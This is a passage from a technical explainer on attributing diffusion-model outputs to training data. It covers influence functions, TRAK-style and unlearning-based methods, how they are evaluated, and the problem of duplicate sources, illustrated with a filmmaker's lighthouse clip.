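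The gradient for the example 10 is $2(4-10)=-12$, and the Hessian is 2. The estimated shift is $\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{2}\times(-12)=-1.5$, which gives an estimated new mean of 2.5. This shift is too small in magnitude because it uses the curvature of all four examples, while only three remain after the removal. In this model the true shift is always $N/(N-1)$ times the estimate, a factor of 4/3 here and almost exactly 1 for 15 million examples. In a neural network the curvature also changes as the weights move, and there is no such simple correction.

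Now suppose the output is 9. The model's loss on it is $(4-9)^2=25$, with gradient $-10$, and the influence score of the example 10 is $\frac{1}{4}\times(-10)\times\frac{1}{2}\times(-12)=15$. The scores of 1, 2 and 3 are −7.5, −5 and −2.5. Retraining without the 10 raises the loss by 24, from 25 to 49, so the estimate of 15 has the right sign but is too small.

The four scores sum to zero. This happens for any output when the weights are at an exact minimum, because the gradients of the training examples sum to zero there.

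### Grading the estimates

To check influence scores on a real model, researchers have to retrain it, and the usual way is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which comes from *TRAK* (2023). They draw $M$ random subsets $D_1,\dots,D_M$ of the training set, often half of it each, train a model on each subset, and record its loss on the output $x$. For each subset they also add up the influence scores of the examples left out, which gives the predicted rise in the loss. The LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$, a correlation between ranks, of the two lists. With the sign convention used here,

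$$\text{LDS}(x)=\rho\Big(\big\{\ell_x(\theta^*(D_m))\big\}_{m=1}^{M},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{k\notin D_m} I(k,x)\big\}_{m=1}^{M}\Big)$$

The toy case has six subsets of two examples.

| Examples kept | Retrained mean | Actual loss on 9 | Summed scores of examples left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 56.25 | 12.5 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 49 | 10 |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | 42.25 | 7.5 |
| 1, 10 | 5.5 | 12.25 | −7.5 |
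| 2, 10 | 6 | 9 | −10 |
| 3, 10 | 6.5 | 6.25 | −12.5 |

The last two columns rank the subsets in the same order, so the LDS is 1, or 100%. But the scores predict a loss of 37.5 (25 + 12.5) for the first subset, and the actual loss is 56.25. A perfect LDS shows only that the estimates correctly rank the effects of removing different halves of the data. It doesn't measure how well they predict the effect of removing one clip.

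The test also takes a lot of computation. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) train three models with different random seeds on each of 64 subsets, for a total of 192 models per dataset. This is partly why published scores for diffusion models come mostly from small images.

### What diffusion models make harder

A diffusion model's loss on one image is an average over noise levels and noise draws, so estimating a single gradient well takes many passes through the network. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, using CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 pictures of cars and horses, each 32 pixels square. With TRAK, a method related to influence functions that needs less compute, the LDS on generated images rose from 5.1% with 10 noise levels per image to 12.1% with 100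 and 15.5% with 1,000.

The Hessian is far too big to store. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) uses a network with 38.3 million weights for these thumbnails. The network's Hessian has about 1.5 quadrillion entries, which would take up 5.9 petabytes at four bytes each. It may also have no inverse, because a network's loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Practitioners therefore use damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal and pulls the estimates towards zero. With $\lambda=2$ in the toy case, the estimated shift halves to −0.75, and the predicted mean is 3.25.

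The loss on the output is also only a stand-in for what the filmmaker wants to know, which is whether the generator would have been less likely to produce that video without her clip. The probability that a diffusion model produces a particular output is hard to calculate and harder to differentiate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried substitutes for it, including the ordinary denoising loss and a standard lower bound on the log-probability. The bound is made up of the same errors as the loss, with different weights for the noise levels. They predicted changes in the bound better when they put the gradient of the loss into the formula instead of the gradient of the bound itself. In a related pattern, errors at heavy noise often predicted changes at lighter noise levels well, but the researchers could not fully explain why.

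### K-FAC: two small matrices per layer

Mlodozeniec and colleagues first replace the Hessian with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which ignores the curvature of the network itself and keeps the curvature that comes from the squared error:

$$G=\mathbb{E}\left[2\,J^\top J\right]$$

$J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the weights, and the average is over training images, noise levels and noise draws. $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so adding a little damping always makes it invertible.

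It is still as big as the Hessian. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, shrinks it by ignoring interactions between layers and approximating each layer's block with two small matrices:

$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx\mathbb{E}\left[a a^\top\right]\otimes\mathbb{E}\left[b b^\top\right]$$

Here $a$ is the numbers that enter the layer, $b$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the numbers that leave it, and the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of $G$ has a trillion entries, while the two factors have two million between them. The inverse of the product is the Kronecker product of the factors' inverses, so each factor can be inverted separately. For the 38.3-million-weight network, the inverse takes 1.57 gigabytes.

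This saving can reduce accuracy, because K-FAC multiplies two averages where the exact block averages the products. For example, if a layer has one input and one output, and $a^2$ and $b^2$ are both 1 for one image and both 9 for another, the exact average is (1 + 81) / 2 = 41, but K-FAC gives 5 × 5 = 25. The approximation is good when images with large inputs don't also tend to have large gradients. EK-FAC, a refinement, corrects the size of the curvature along the main directions, and it improved the LDS in every configuration that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried. For language models, Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from it.

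K-FAC influence achieved a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting and was much less sensitive to the amount of damping, which is useful in practice because tuning the damping requires retrained models to test against. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also deleted the highest-scoring 2% and 10% of images and retrained. Deleting the images ranked highest by K-FAC had a larger effect than deleting those ranked highest by the other methods.

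The sizes of the predicted changes were inaccurate. When the researchers retrained on random halves of the data, the loss on a generated image nearly always rose, but the scores predicted rises and falls about equally often. The toy table has the same fault because its scores sum to zero. The predictions for leaving out each half of the data are therefore equal and opposite (12.5 and −12.5 in the first and last rows), even though losing either half leaves the model with less to learn from. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions are useful for exploring a model's behaviour but need more work before anyone relies on the numbers in a copyright dispute.

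Influence functions also need a lot of computing. For 200 outputs and the 50,000 thumbnails of CIFAR-10, K-FAC influence took about 41 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of examples, 15 million thumbnails would take about 17 months. A large company could spread that work over hundreds of processors.

### Cheaper scores

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to leave out the Hessian, which makes the score the dot product $\nabla\ell_x\cdot\nabla\ell_k$. TracIn, a 2020 method, derives this score from the training process. A training step of size $\eta$ on example $k$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell_k$, which lowers the loss on $x$ by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell_x\cdot\nabla\ell_k$. The sum of these reductions over training is the example's total contribution. In practice, a version called TracInCP adds them up over a few saved copies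 of the model.

Leaving out the Hessian can reverse the ranking of two training clips. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and the output's gradient is (1, 1). Clip A has gradient (10, 0) and clip B has (0, 1). The dot products are 10 and 1, so A seems to matter ten times as much. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.1 for A and 1 for B. The first weight might control something every clip shares, such as overall brightness, which the model would still learn from thousands of other clips without A. The second might control how a wave climbs a wall, which few clips show.

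TRAK keeps a form of curvature but makes the gradients shorter. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that compresses millions of numbers to $k$ numbers, often 32,768. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve dot products. If $\phi(x)$ is the shortened gradient for the output and the rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients of the training examples, the score of example $i$ is

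$$\phi(x)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi(x_i)$$

multiplied by a weighting term that equals 1 when the method scores changes in the training loss itself. The matrix to invert is only $k\times k$.

It is unclear how far the gradients can be compressed. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines the method's approximations separately and finds that assuming the model responds linearly to small changes preserves most of the ranking. Aggressive projection does more damage. As $k$ fell from 1,350 to 450, exact agreement on the most helpful example fell from 68% to 26%. But in *TRAK*, the LDS rose with $k$ only up to a point and then declined, perhaps because a coarse projection also suppresses noise. Those tests used classifiers. For diffusion models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found they couldn't use fewer than 32,768 dimensions without a significant loss.

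When adapting TRAK to diffusion models, Zheng and colleagues got much better results from gradients of $\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, the squared size of the network's noise prediction, than from gradients of the denoising loss. This is surprising because the denoising loss is what the model minimizes and what the LDS measures, while $\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$ does not depend on whether the prediction is right. With 100 noise levels and 4,096 dimensions, their method, D-TRAK, raised the LDS on generated CIFAR-2 images from 12.1% to 22.6%. When they blended the two choices in varying proportions, the theoretically correct one, the denoising loss alone, performed worst.

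Their tentative explanation starts from the gradient of the loss, $2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, and the gradient of the squared size, $2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta$. Both contain $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, which describes how the prediction responds to the weights, but the first multiplies it by the model's error and the second by the prediction itself. If the true noise is 1.0 and the prediction is 0.9, the error is −0.1. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the useful information is in $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$ and that the errors obscure it.

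Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that Zheng's team chose these changes for their effect on the LDS, with no theory behind them. The objection is fair, but D-TRAK also did well on a different test. For each of 60 generated pictures, Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images, retrained, and generated the picture again from the same random start. On CIFAR-2, the median similarity between old and new pictures was 0.881 after removing D-TRAK's choices and 0.943 after removing TRAK's. The pictures were still broadly alike, though, even after losing a fifth of the training set.

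*Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) scores a training example by how much removing it would change the model's predicted noise, rather than the loss.

### Image scores, with and without gradients

All of these methods need the model's weights, which the filmmaker won't have if the generator is a commercial service. Zhao and colleagues designed a method that uses only the training images and the output. They start from a mathematical result about the ideal denoiser. Given a finite training set, the denoiser that minimizes the loss exactly produces a weighted average of the training images, and the weights depend only on how close each one is to the noisy input. If the denoiser sees only a small patch at a time and treats all positions alike, as some image networks roughly do, the same holds for patches. For a noisy patch $p$, the weight of a training patch $u$ is

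$$W(u\mid p)=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert p-\alpha_t u\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left(-\lVert p-\alpha_t v\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of signal and noise, and the sum runs over all training patches $v$. Take patches of a single number, with $\alpha_t=0.8$, $\sigma_t=0.6$ and $p=0.5$. If the training patches are 0.5 and 1.5, their weights are 0.66 and 0.34. Zhao and colleagues add noise to the generated image, compute the weights for every patch at five noise levels and two resolutions, and add up each training image's 100 largest weights at each position.

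*FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) also works without gradients, but on paintings. It compares embeddings from a large image network, gives more weight to unusual training paintings, and then boosts those close to the output in a graph of art-historical facts, such as who taught whom.

The table gives the average LDS on generated images, in percent. The CIFAR models are small generators trained from scratch. ArtBench has 5,000 training paintings in each of ten styles. Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on two or five of these styles, so the scores cover only the fine-tuning paintings, not the images used to train the original model. CLIP similarity is the cosine between embeddings from a general-purpose network trained on images and captions. TracInCP, TRAK, D-TRAK and the Diffusion Attribution Score use 100 noise levels.

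| Method | Uses the model's gradients | CIFAR-2 (5,000 images) | CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | ArtBench-2 (at most 10,000) | ArtBench-5 (at most 25,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | no | 4.0 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| TracInCP | yes | 3.7 | 1.4 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| TRAK | yes | 15.9 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| D-TRAK | yes | 25.7 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | yes | – | – | 32.3 | 32.8 |
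| Patch similarity (Zhao and colleagues) | no | 15.9 | 7.4 | – | – |
| FrED (Aivalis and colleagues) | no | – | – | 21.3 | 18.4 |

K-FAC influence has no row because Mlodozeniec and colleagues graded it against retrained models of their own.

Even the best of these scores is modest. If predictions and outcomes vary roughly normally, an LDS of 25% means that the method correctly picks which of two random subsets leads to the higher loss about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every method with results on both CIFAR sets scores lower with 50,000 training images than with 5,000, as Zheng and colleagues expected. Commercial video generators train on far more examples, so these figures probably overstate how well the methods would work on them.

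Patch similarity also compares less favorably with TRAK in this table than in Zhao and colleagues' own comparison, where it scores 15.9% on CIFAR-2 against TRAK's 5.8%. That TRAK score matches the one Zheng and colleagues got with only 10 noise levels. With 100, TRAK catches up with patch similarity on CIFAR-2 and beats it on CIFAR-10. Patch similarity still does far better than CLIP, and it's remarkable that a method that doesn't use the model can predict anything about retraining it.

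It can do so because different models trained on the same images tend to learn similar things from them. But the method necessarily gives the same scores for every model trained on a given dataset, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as "a principled guess" about influence. It is a similarity measure whose scores match the results of retraining better than CLIP's do. If the filmmaker's shot closely matched the generated lighthouse, it would score highly whether or not the developers had used it, as it would with the copy detectors.

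Simple similarity can also beat gradient-based methods at finding content. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies of language models in which a standard keyword search was more reliable than gradient-based scores at finding training texts that state a given fact. A text that states the fact is not necessarily the one the model learned it from, so the two kinds of method may have been measuring different things.

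### A different question from retraining

The derivation assumed that training ends at the single lowest point of the loss. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop before reaching any of them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects the estimates. They trained several small networks to recognize handwritten digits, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with the change after retraining from scratch. The rank correlation between the two was 0.01 for a simple network and −0.06 for ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, so the estimates contained essentially no information about the effect of retraining.

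Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining to three causes. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum of the loss from the one near the finished model. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to their current values, while retraining does not. If the original model stopped training early, further training improves its fit to all the data, which changes the model for reasons unrelated to the removed example. Treating the model as linear and inverting the curvature inexactly caused much smaller errors.

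They then showed that the estimates do closely match something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. With a squared-error loss, it is the solution to

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\rVert^2-\varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's prediction for example $i$, $\theta^s$ are the weights of the finished model and $\varepsilon=1/N$. The middle term rewards a higher loss on example $k$. The other two penalize changes to the predictions on the training data and to the weights. Against this target the rank correlation was 0.99 for the simple network and 0.76 for ResNet-20.

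In the lighthouse case, the formula describes making the finished generator forget the filmmaker's clip while otherwise changing the generator as little as possible. Counterfactual dependence instead concerns what the generator would have produced if she had never posted the clip.

Bae and colleagues still see value in influence functions despite this. They argue that many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't require exact retraining. For models that stopped training early, they consider influence functions arguably more useful than retraining, because the effect of extra training gets in the way of studying a single example. Neither argument helps someone who needs to know what the model would have generated if a clip had been left out of training.

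Experiments on diffusion models provide better evidence for influence functions. Zheng and colleagues and Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained models and found that the scores predicted the results better than chance. They removed 2% to 50% of the data, whereas Bae and colleagues removed one random example, whose effect may be too small to distinguish from that of a new random seed. The evidence therefore supports influence scores for large groups of images, but it remains unclear whether they work for a single clip. It is also hard to credit the derivation for the success with groups, because Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the model as linear grows sharply as more examples are removed.

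Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores without relying on small differences in loss. They picked out the training sentences with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world. They then trained one language model on all the data and another without those sentences, which let them check that the first model had learned the property from them. Finally, they checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method. A high score can come from another feature that tends to accompany the property. The filmmaker's clip might score highly for the grey light it shares with thousands of other storm clips, even if the model learned how a wave climbs a wall from someone else's footage.

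## Would the output be different if the clip had been left out?

An influence score predicts how a video would change if the model were retrained without a given clip. A developer who actually retrains the model without the filmmaker's clip needs to know how much the lighthouse video would change after any retraining, even with the clip included, to tell whether leaving it out made a difference.

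### Same noise, same picture

For images, the output would change very little. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026), Serrà, Goswami and colleagues trained small image generators, discarded 40% of the training images at random, retrained from scratch, and generated again from the same starting noise. The new pictures closely resembled the old ones. On CIFAR-10, most pairs scored between 0.8 and 1 on SSIM, which compares the local structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical.

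This property is called seed consistency. If a program adds no new noise while generating, the picture depends only on the starting noise, the prompt and the network. So if two networks trained on different selections of the data produce near-identical pictures from the same noise and prompt, they have learned nearly the same function.

Seed consistency makes it possible to compare a picture before and after training images are removed. If removing 1,000 chosen images alters the picture much more than removing 1,000 random ones, the chosen images influenced the picture. An unchanged picture is harder to interpret, because other images may have filled in for the missing ones.

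### Attribute, remove, retrain, regenerate

Serrà and colleagues use seed consistency to grade attribution methods in a leave-k-out test. They generate 20 pictures with a model trained on all the data. For each picture, they use the method under test to rank the training images and put the top 2% on a removal list. They delete everything on the 20 lists, retrain from scratch, and regenerate the 20 pictures from the same noise. Then they do the same with lists drawn at random. The method's score is an AUC, the chance that a picture regenerated after the method's removals is less like its original than one regenerated after random removals. A score of 0.5 means the method does no better than a random list. Six runs with different seeds give 120 pictures per method.

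Deleting all 20 lists at once takes one retraining run instead of 20, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The lists could cover up to 40% of the training set, and a picture might change because of images on the other 19 lists. For most methods the lists overlapped by only 2% to 7%, so at least those methods were not deleting the same few central images every time.

Serrà and colleagues consider this the only reliable way to grade attribution for diffusion models. They advise against the LDS, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses of models trained on random subsets of the data, and cite earlier work on its problems but don't describe them. One problem follows from seed consistency. Models trained on different random halves of the data may generate nearly the same picture from the same seed, so the LDS could be ranking them by differences in loss that aren't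 visible in the output.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) argues that the other problem is the loss itself. Suppose the true noise at one position is 1.0 and the model predicts 0.9, while a model retrained without some clip predicts 1.1. Both squared errors are 0.01, so the loss is the same, but the prediction has moved by 0.2 and the next denoising step will give a different result.

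### Making the model forget the output

Serrà and colleagues ran the test to evaluate their own method, MUCS. It makes a copy of the model forget the output, then checks which training images the copy has become worse at denoising. This replaces leaving out training images one by one. One reason to expect it to work is that the Hessian in the influence formula is symmetric, so a training image's score for an output equals the output's score for that training image. The symmetry holds only for the formula's small, linear changes, and the evidence that it carries over to real forgetting is empirical.

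To make the copy forget output $x$, MUCS continues training it on the original data while pushing up its loss on $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}-\lambda\,\min\big(\mathcal{L}(x),\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}$ is the loss of an untrained network. Capping the second term at this value keeps the optimization from ruining the model to raise the loss on $x$ further. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2, and forgetting stops when the loss on $x$ reaches 95% of the cap.

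MUCS then measures the loss on each training image at 100 combinations of noise level and noise draw. If $a_j$ is the original model's loss at the $j$-th combination and $b_j$ is the copy's loss, the image's score is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\frac{b_j-a_j}{b_j+a_j}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An image whose loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2 gets 0.33, and one whose loss rises from 0.5 to 0.6 gets 0.09, though the plain difference is 0.1 for both. Every image and both models get the same 100 combinations. This matters more than anything else in the design: with fresh noise for each measurement, the AUC on the hardest dataset fell by 19%, because the loss varies so much from one noise draw to the next.

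Averaged over four measures of picture similarity, MUCS reached an AUC of 0.897 on CIFAR-10, 0.843 on the paintings of ArtBench-10, and 0.757 on the captioned photographs of MS-COCO. The Diffusion Attribution Score, the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, reached 0.786, 0.762, and 0.715 on the same three datasets. Two older methods based on forgetting did much worse, and one of them was barely distinguishable from random. Serrà and colleagues reimplemented the earlier methods themselves and tuned the two older ones only on CIFAR-10, which may have lowered their scores on the other datasets.

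### Attribution in milliseconds

MUCS has to unlearn each output separately and then go through the whole training set. This took 23 minutes per output on CIFAR-10 and 57 minutes on MS-COCO, which has about 2.4 times as many images. At that rate, a set of 15 million thumbnails would take about five days per output.

Liu and colleagues, a team that includes Serrà, cut this cost in two steps. They first define influence by how the model's predictions change, which avoids the problem with the loss. For a model that predicts noise, the influence of example $k$ on output $x$ is

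$$\tau(k,x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w_t\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta\setminus k}(x_t,t)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $x_t$ is the output with noise added, $\theta\setminus k$ are the weights after retraining without $k$, and $w_t$ weights the noise levels. Their method, TID, estimates this without retraining, from gradients and K-FAC's small matrices. Some of the mathematics turned out to be dispensable. When they put back a correction that the derivation calls for, the AUC moved by 0.3%.

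The second step trains a small network, TIDE, to imitate TID's rankings. TIDE converts the diffusion model's internal activations as it denoises an image into a list of 768 numbers. It is trained so that ranking images by the cosine similarity of their lists reproduces TID's order. The developer computes the lists for the training set once. After that, attributing a new output is an embedding search that takes milliseconds, less time than generating the image. The search works the same way as a CLIP search, but the embedding is trained to reflect influence instead of appearance.

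The table gives the average AUCs that Liu and colleagues measured with the leave-k-out test, again removing the top 2% for each of 20 outputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | ArtBench-10 (49,917) | MS-COCO (118,287) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity (another image embedding) | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
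| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

The gap between influence methods and plain similarity is wide on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10 but narrow on MS-COCO, the dataset most like a commercial one. Serrà and colleagues found that combining MUCS with similarity scores raised its AUC on MS-COCO from 0.757 to 0.801 but lowered it on the other two datasets. On captioned photographs, then, the two approaches seem to capture different information.

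The images a method ranks highest give little idea of how good it is. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, all the methods that Liu and colleagues compared put skateboarding photographs first, so a rights holder would find any of these lists convincing. Liu and colleagues warn that the scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment.

These experiments are much smaller in scale than video generation. The pictures are at most 64 pixels square, or 12,288 numbers, while Wan's model works on 4.8 million numbers for a five-second clip. A set of 15 million clips would be about 127 times the size of MS-COCO, and 2% of it would be 300,000 clips. The test also gets harder as the removal list gets shorter. TIDE's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.938 when the lists held 5% of the images, 0.858 at 2% and 0.784 at 1%. Even 1% is 500 pictures per output, and none of these experiments tested the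 removal of just one image.

### Two copies of the same clip

As with the fan's repost, removing a single clip may change nothing even when the output copies it. In a toy example, each clip is a single number, and the generator returns the training clip closest to its starting noise. The training set holds an unrelated clip at 2, the filmmaker's shot at 7 and the fan's identical repost at 7. The starting noise is 6.

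| Clips removed | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | – |
| the filmmaker's shot | 7 | 0 |
| the repost | 7 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 5 |

Adding up the two single effects gives zero, while the joint effect is as large as it can be.

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, produced the same pattern in working image generators, built so that they could remove a source of training data without retraining. They gave each of two invented characters two nearly identical sources. With every source in place, the right character appeared in 75% of the test pictures. With one of its two sources removed, it appeared in 73% or 76%, depending on which one. With both removed, it never appeared. Removing one source did raise the denoising loss, but by less than half as much as removing both.

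Another option is to remove a shot together with all its copies and attribute the output to the footage instead of the file. This requires deciding which clips belong in the group. Trying every pair of clips in a set of 15 million would take about 112 trillion retraining runs, so in practice an embedding search has to propose the group. A cropped repost that falls just under the search's threshold stays in the training set and keeps the output unchanged.

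Deleting too large a group of clips causes the opposite problem. If a developer deletes every clip of a stormy lighthouse and the output changes, the change shows only that the output depends on stormy lighthouse clips in general. It would be fairer to compare deleting every copy of the filmmaker's footage with deleting the same number of lighthouse clips by other people. If the first changes the output much more, that points to her footage in particular. Each comparison takes two more training runs of the full generator, and a careful examiner would want several runs of each kind.

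One can average over many groups instead of picking one. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by adding the clips in every possible order and giving each one its average contribution. In the toy case, with the unrelated clip always present, the first copy added accounts for the whole change of 5 and the second for none of it, so each averages 2.5. This is fair to the two files, but it reduces the filmmaker's share as copies spread. If fans had posted 99 copies, her upload would get a hundredth of the credit for her own shot.

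### Leaving out one image, person or artist

Many training items teach a model much the same thing, and deliberate copies are the extreme case. To measure how far this goes, Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, worked out how each generated picture would have changed without each unit of training data in turn. A unit was one image, all images of one person or all works by one artist. The largest change is the picture's counterfactual radius, so a small radius means that no single unit made much difference.

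Researchers avoided thousands of retraining runs by training ensembles of diffusion models. Each model trains on part of the data, and the ensemble averages the models' predictions. Each unit of training data gets a codeword that marks which models train on it. Four models, with two 1s in each codeword, can cover six units: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Dropping the first two models deletes the unit with codeword 1100, because the remaining two were trained only on the other five units. Twenty models, with ten 1s in each codeword, can cover 184,756 units. Dropping half the models is a bigger disturbance than leaving out one picture, so the method should, if anything, exaggerate the changes.

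Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew, for images, people and artists. It also shrank when Dai and Gifford split the data into 96 random parts and removed one part at a time, so the smaller share of data removed from larger sets does not fully explain the trend. They found the same trend with ordinary models trained on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, which they retrained 1,280 times, leaving out one image each time.

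They also tested attribution by resemblance. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose nearest neighbour in the training set was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Without any of Jones's works, the model still produced largely the same picture. Such false attributions became more frequent with larger training sets.

Dai and Gifford conclude that finding one responsible image, person or artist is practically impossible for current commercial models. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because their largest dataset is tiny by commercial standards and most of their data are faces, digits and items of clothing, where every picture resembles many others. They expect the features a model relies on to be spread redundantly through its training data. If so, their conclusion should not hold for features that only a few training examples share,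 and a set of 15 million clips can still contain only a handful that show a storm wave climbing a vertical wall. They also acknowledge that large models sometimes reproduce a training image, and an output like that may be attributable. On their account, deduplication could make attribution easier.

Their result does not contradict the high AUCs of MUCS and TID, because deleting the 1,000 most relevant images from a set of 50,000 also removes most of the redundancy. Dai and Gifford suggest that a lack of dependence could also serve as a legal defence, because it seems to refute the required claim that the alleged copier had access to the work. That seems doubtful, since a developer whose training set contains the filmmaker's shot had access to it, whatever effect the shot had on the model.

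### Does an output that copies nothing have a source?

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested the extreme case of seed consistency. They trained two networks on sets of face photographs with no image in common, then generated from both with the same starting noise. With up to 100 images in each set, the networks reproduced faces from their own training sets, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000 images each, the outputs looked like training images with some distortions. With 100,000 images each, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which did not look like any image in either set.

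One reading is that such a face has no particular source. Replacing every photograph in the training set left it nearly unchanged, so it cannot depend on any one photograph or group of photographs in the set. It reflects what photographs of faces have in common and the network's own tendencies.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, support a different reading. They start from the ideal denoiser behind Zhao and colleagues' patch similarity. Without restrictions, this denoiser settles on a single training image as the noise falls, so it can only reproduce the training set. In a convolutional network, an older design, each part of the output depends only on a small patch of the input. Each region is therefore denoised separately, and distant regions settle on patches from different training images, forming a mosaic. If a picture had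 16 independent regions and each could settle on any of 10 patches, there would be 10 quadrillion possible pictures, nearly all of them new.

The theory has no trained weights. It computes a picture directly from the training images and the starting noise, after the researchers set the patch size for each noise level. Even so, it accounted for about 95% of the pixel variation in pictures from trained convolutional networks (the median $r^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four datasets). On this reading, even an output that copies nothing has sources that could be listed patch by patch.

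The two readings are compatible. If Kamb and Ganguli are right about how the networks work, the two face networks built the same face from different photographs, because each training set held a close enough match for every patch. A patch can therefore come from a particular photograph even if the output would have been much the same without that photograph. Knowing where the patches came from might be enough for someone who wants to pay contributors. But a contributor who claims that the output would not exist without her footage needs to show that the output depended on it, which will seldom be true when the training set is dense.

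The mosaic account is less certain for video because current generators use attention, which lets distant parts of a video affect each other. On networks with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median $r^2$ fell to about 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention combines the patches into coherent objects.

Attribution can also trace a single property, such as shape or colour, rather than a patch. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles, which were not in its training set. The shape and the colour each still have an obvious source. Their method compares the model's internal activations with and without one factor in the prompt. About 92% of its ten best matches for shape, and 94% for colour, were training pictures with the right property. They scored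 the matches by label, without retraining, so the result shows that the method finds pictures with the right shape, but not that the red triangle depended on them.

### Building a model so that a source can come out

All these difficulties come from training one set of weights on everything. Murata and colleagues avoid them by keeping the sources apart from the beginning. They freeze an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and train a separate add-on for each contributor on that contributor's data alone. The add-on is a LoRA, a compact set of changes to the model's weights. At generation time the program adds the changes together:

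$$\theta_S=\theta_0+\sum_{g\in S} w_g(c)\,\Delta\theta_g$$

where $\theta_0$ are the frozen weights, $\Delta\theta_g$ is the add-on of source $g$, and $w_g(c)$ says how much prompt $c$ calls for it. To find out what the model would have drawn without a source, one leaves out its add-on and generates again.

The hard part is choosing the weights. Equal weights ignore the prompt, and the pictures suffer. A selector network trained on all the sources would choose better, but it would retain traces of a source after its removal. So each source rates its relevance to a part of the prompt from its own data, and a fixed rule turns the ratings $r_g$ into shares:

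$$\frac{r_g}{w_0+\sum_h r_h}$$

The constant $w_0$ reserves a share for the frozen model. If $w_0$ is 30 and two artists who both paint mountains have ratings of 90 and 60, their shares are 0.50 and 0.33. Without the first artist, the second one's share rises to 60/(30 + 60) = 0.67, as if the first had never contributed.

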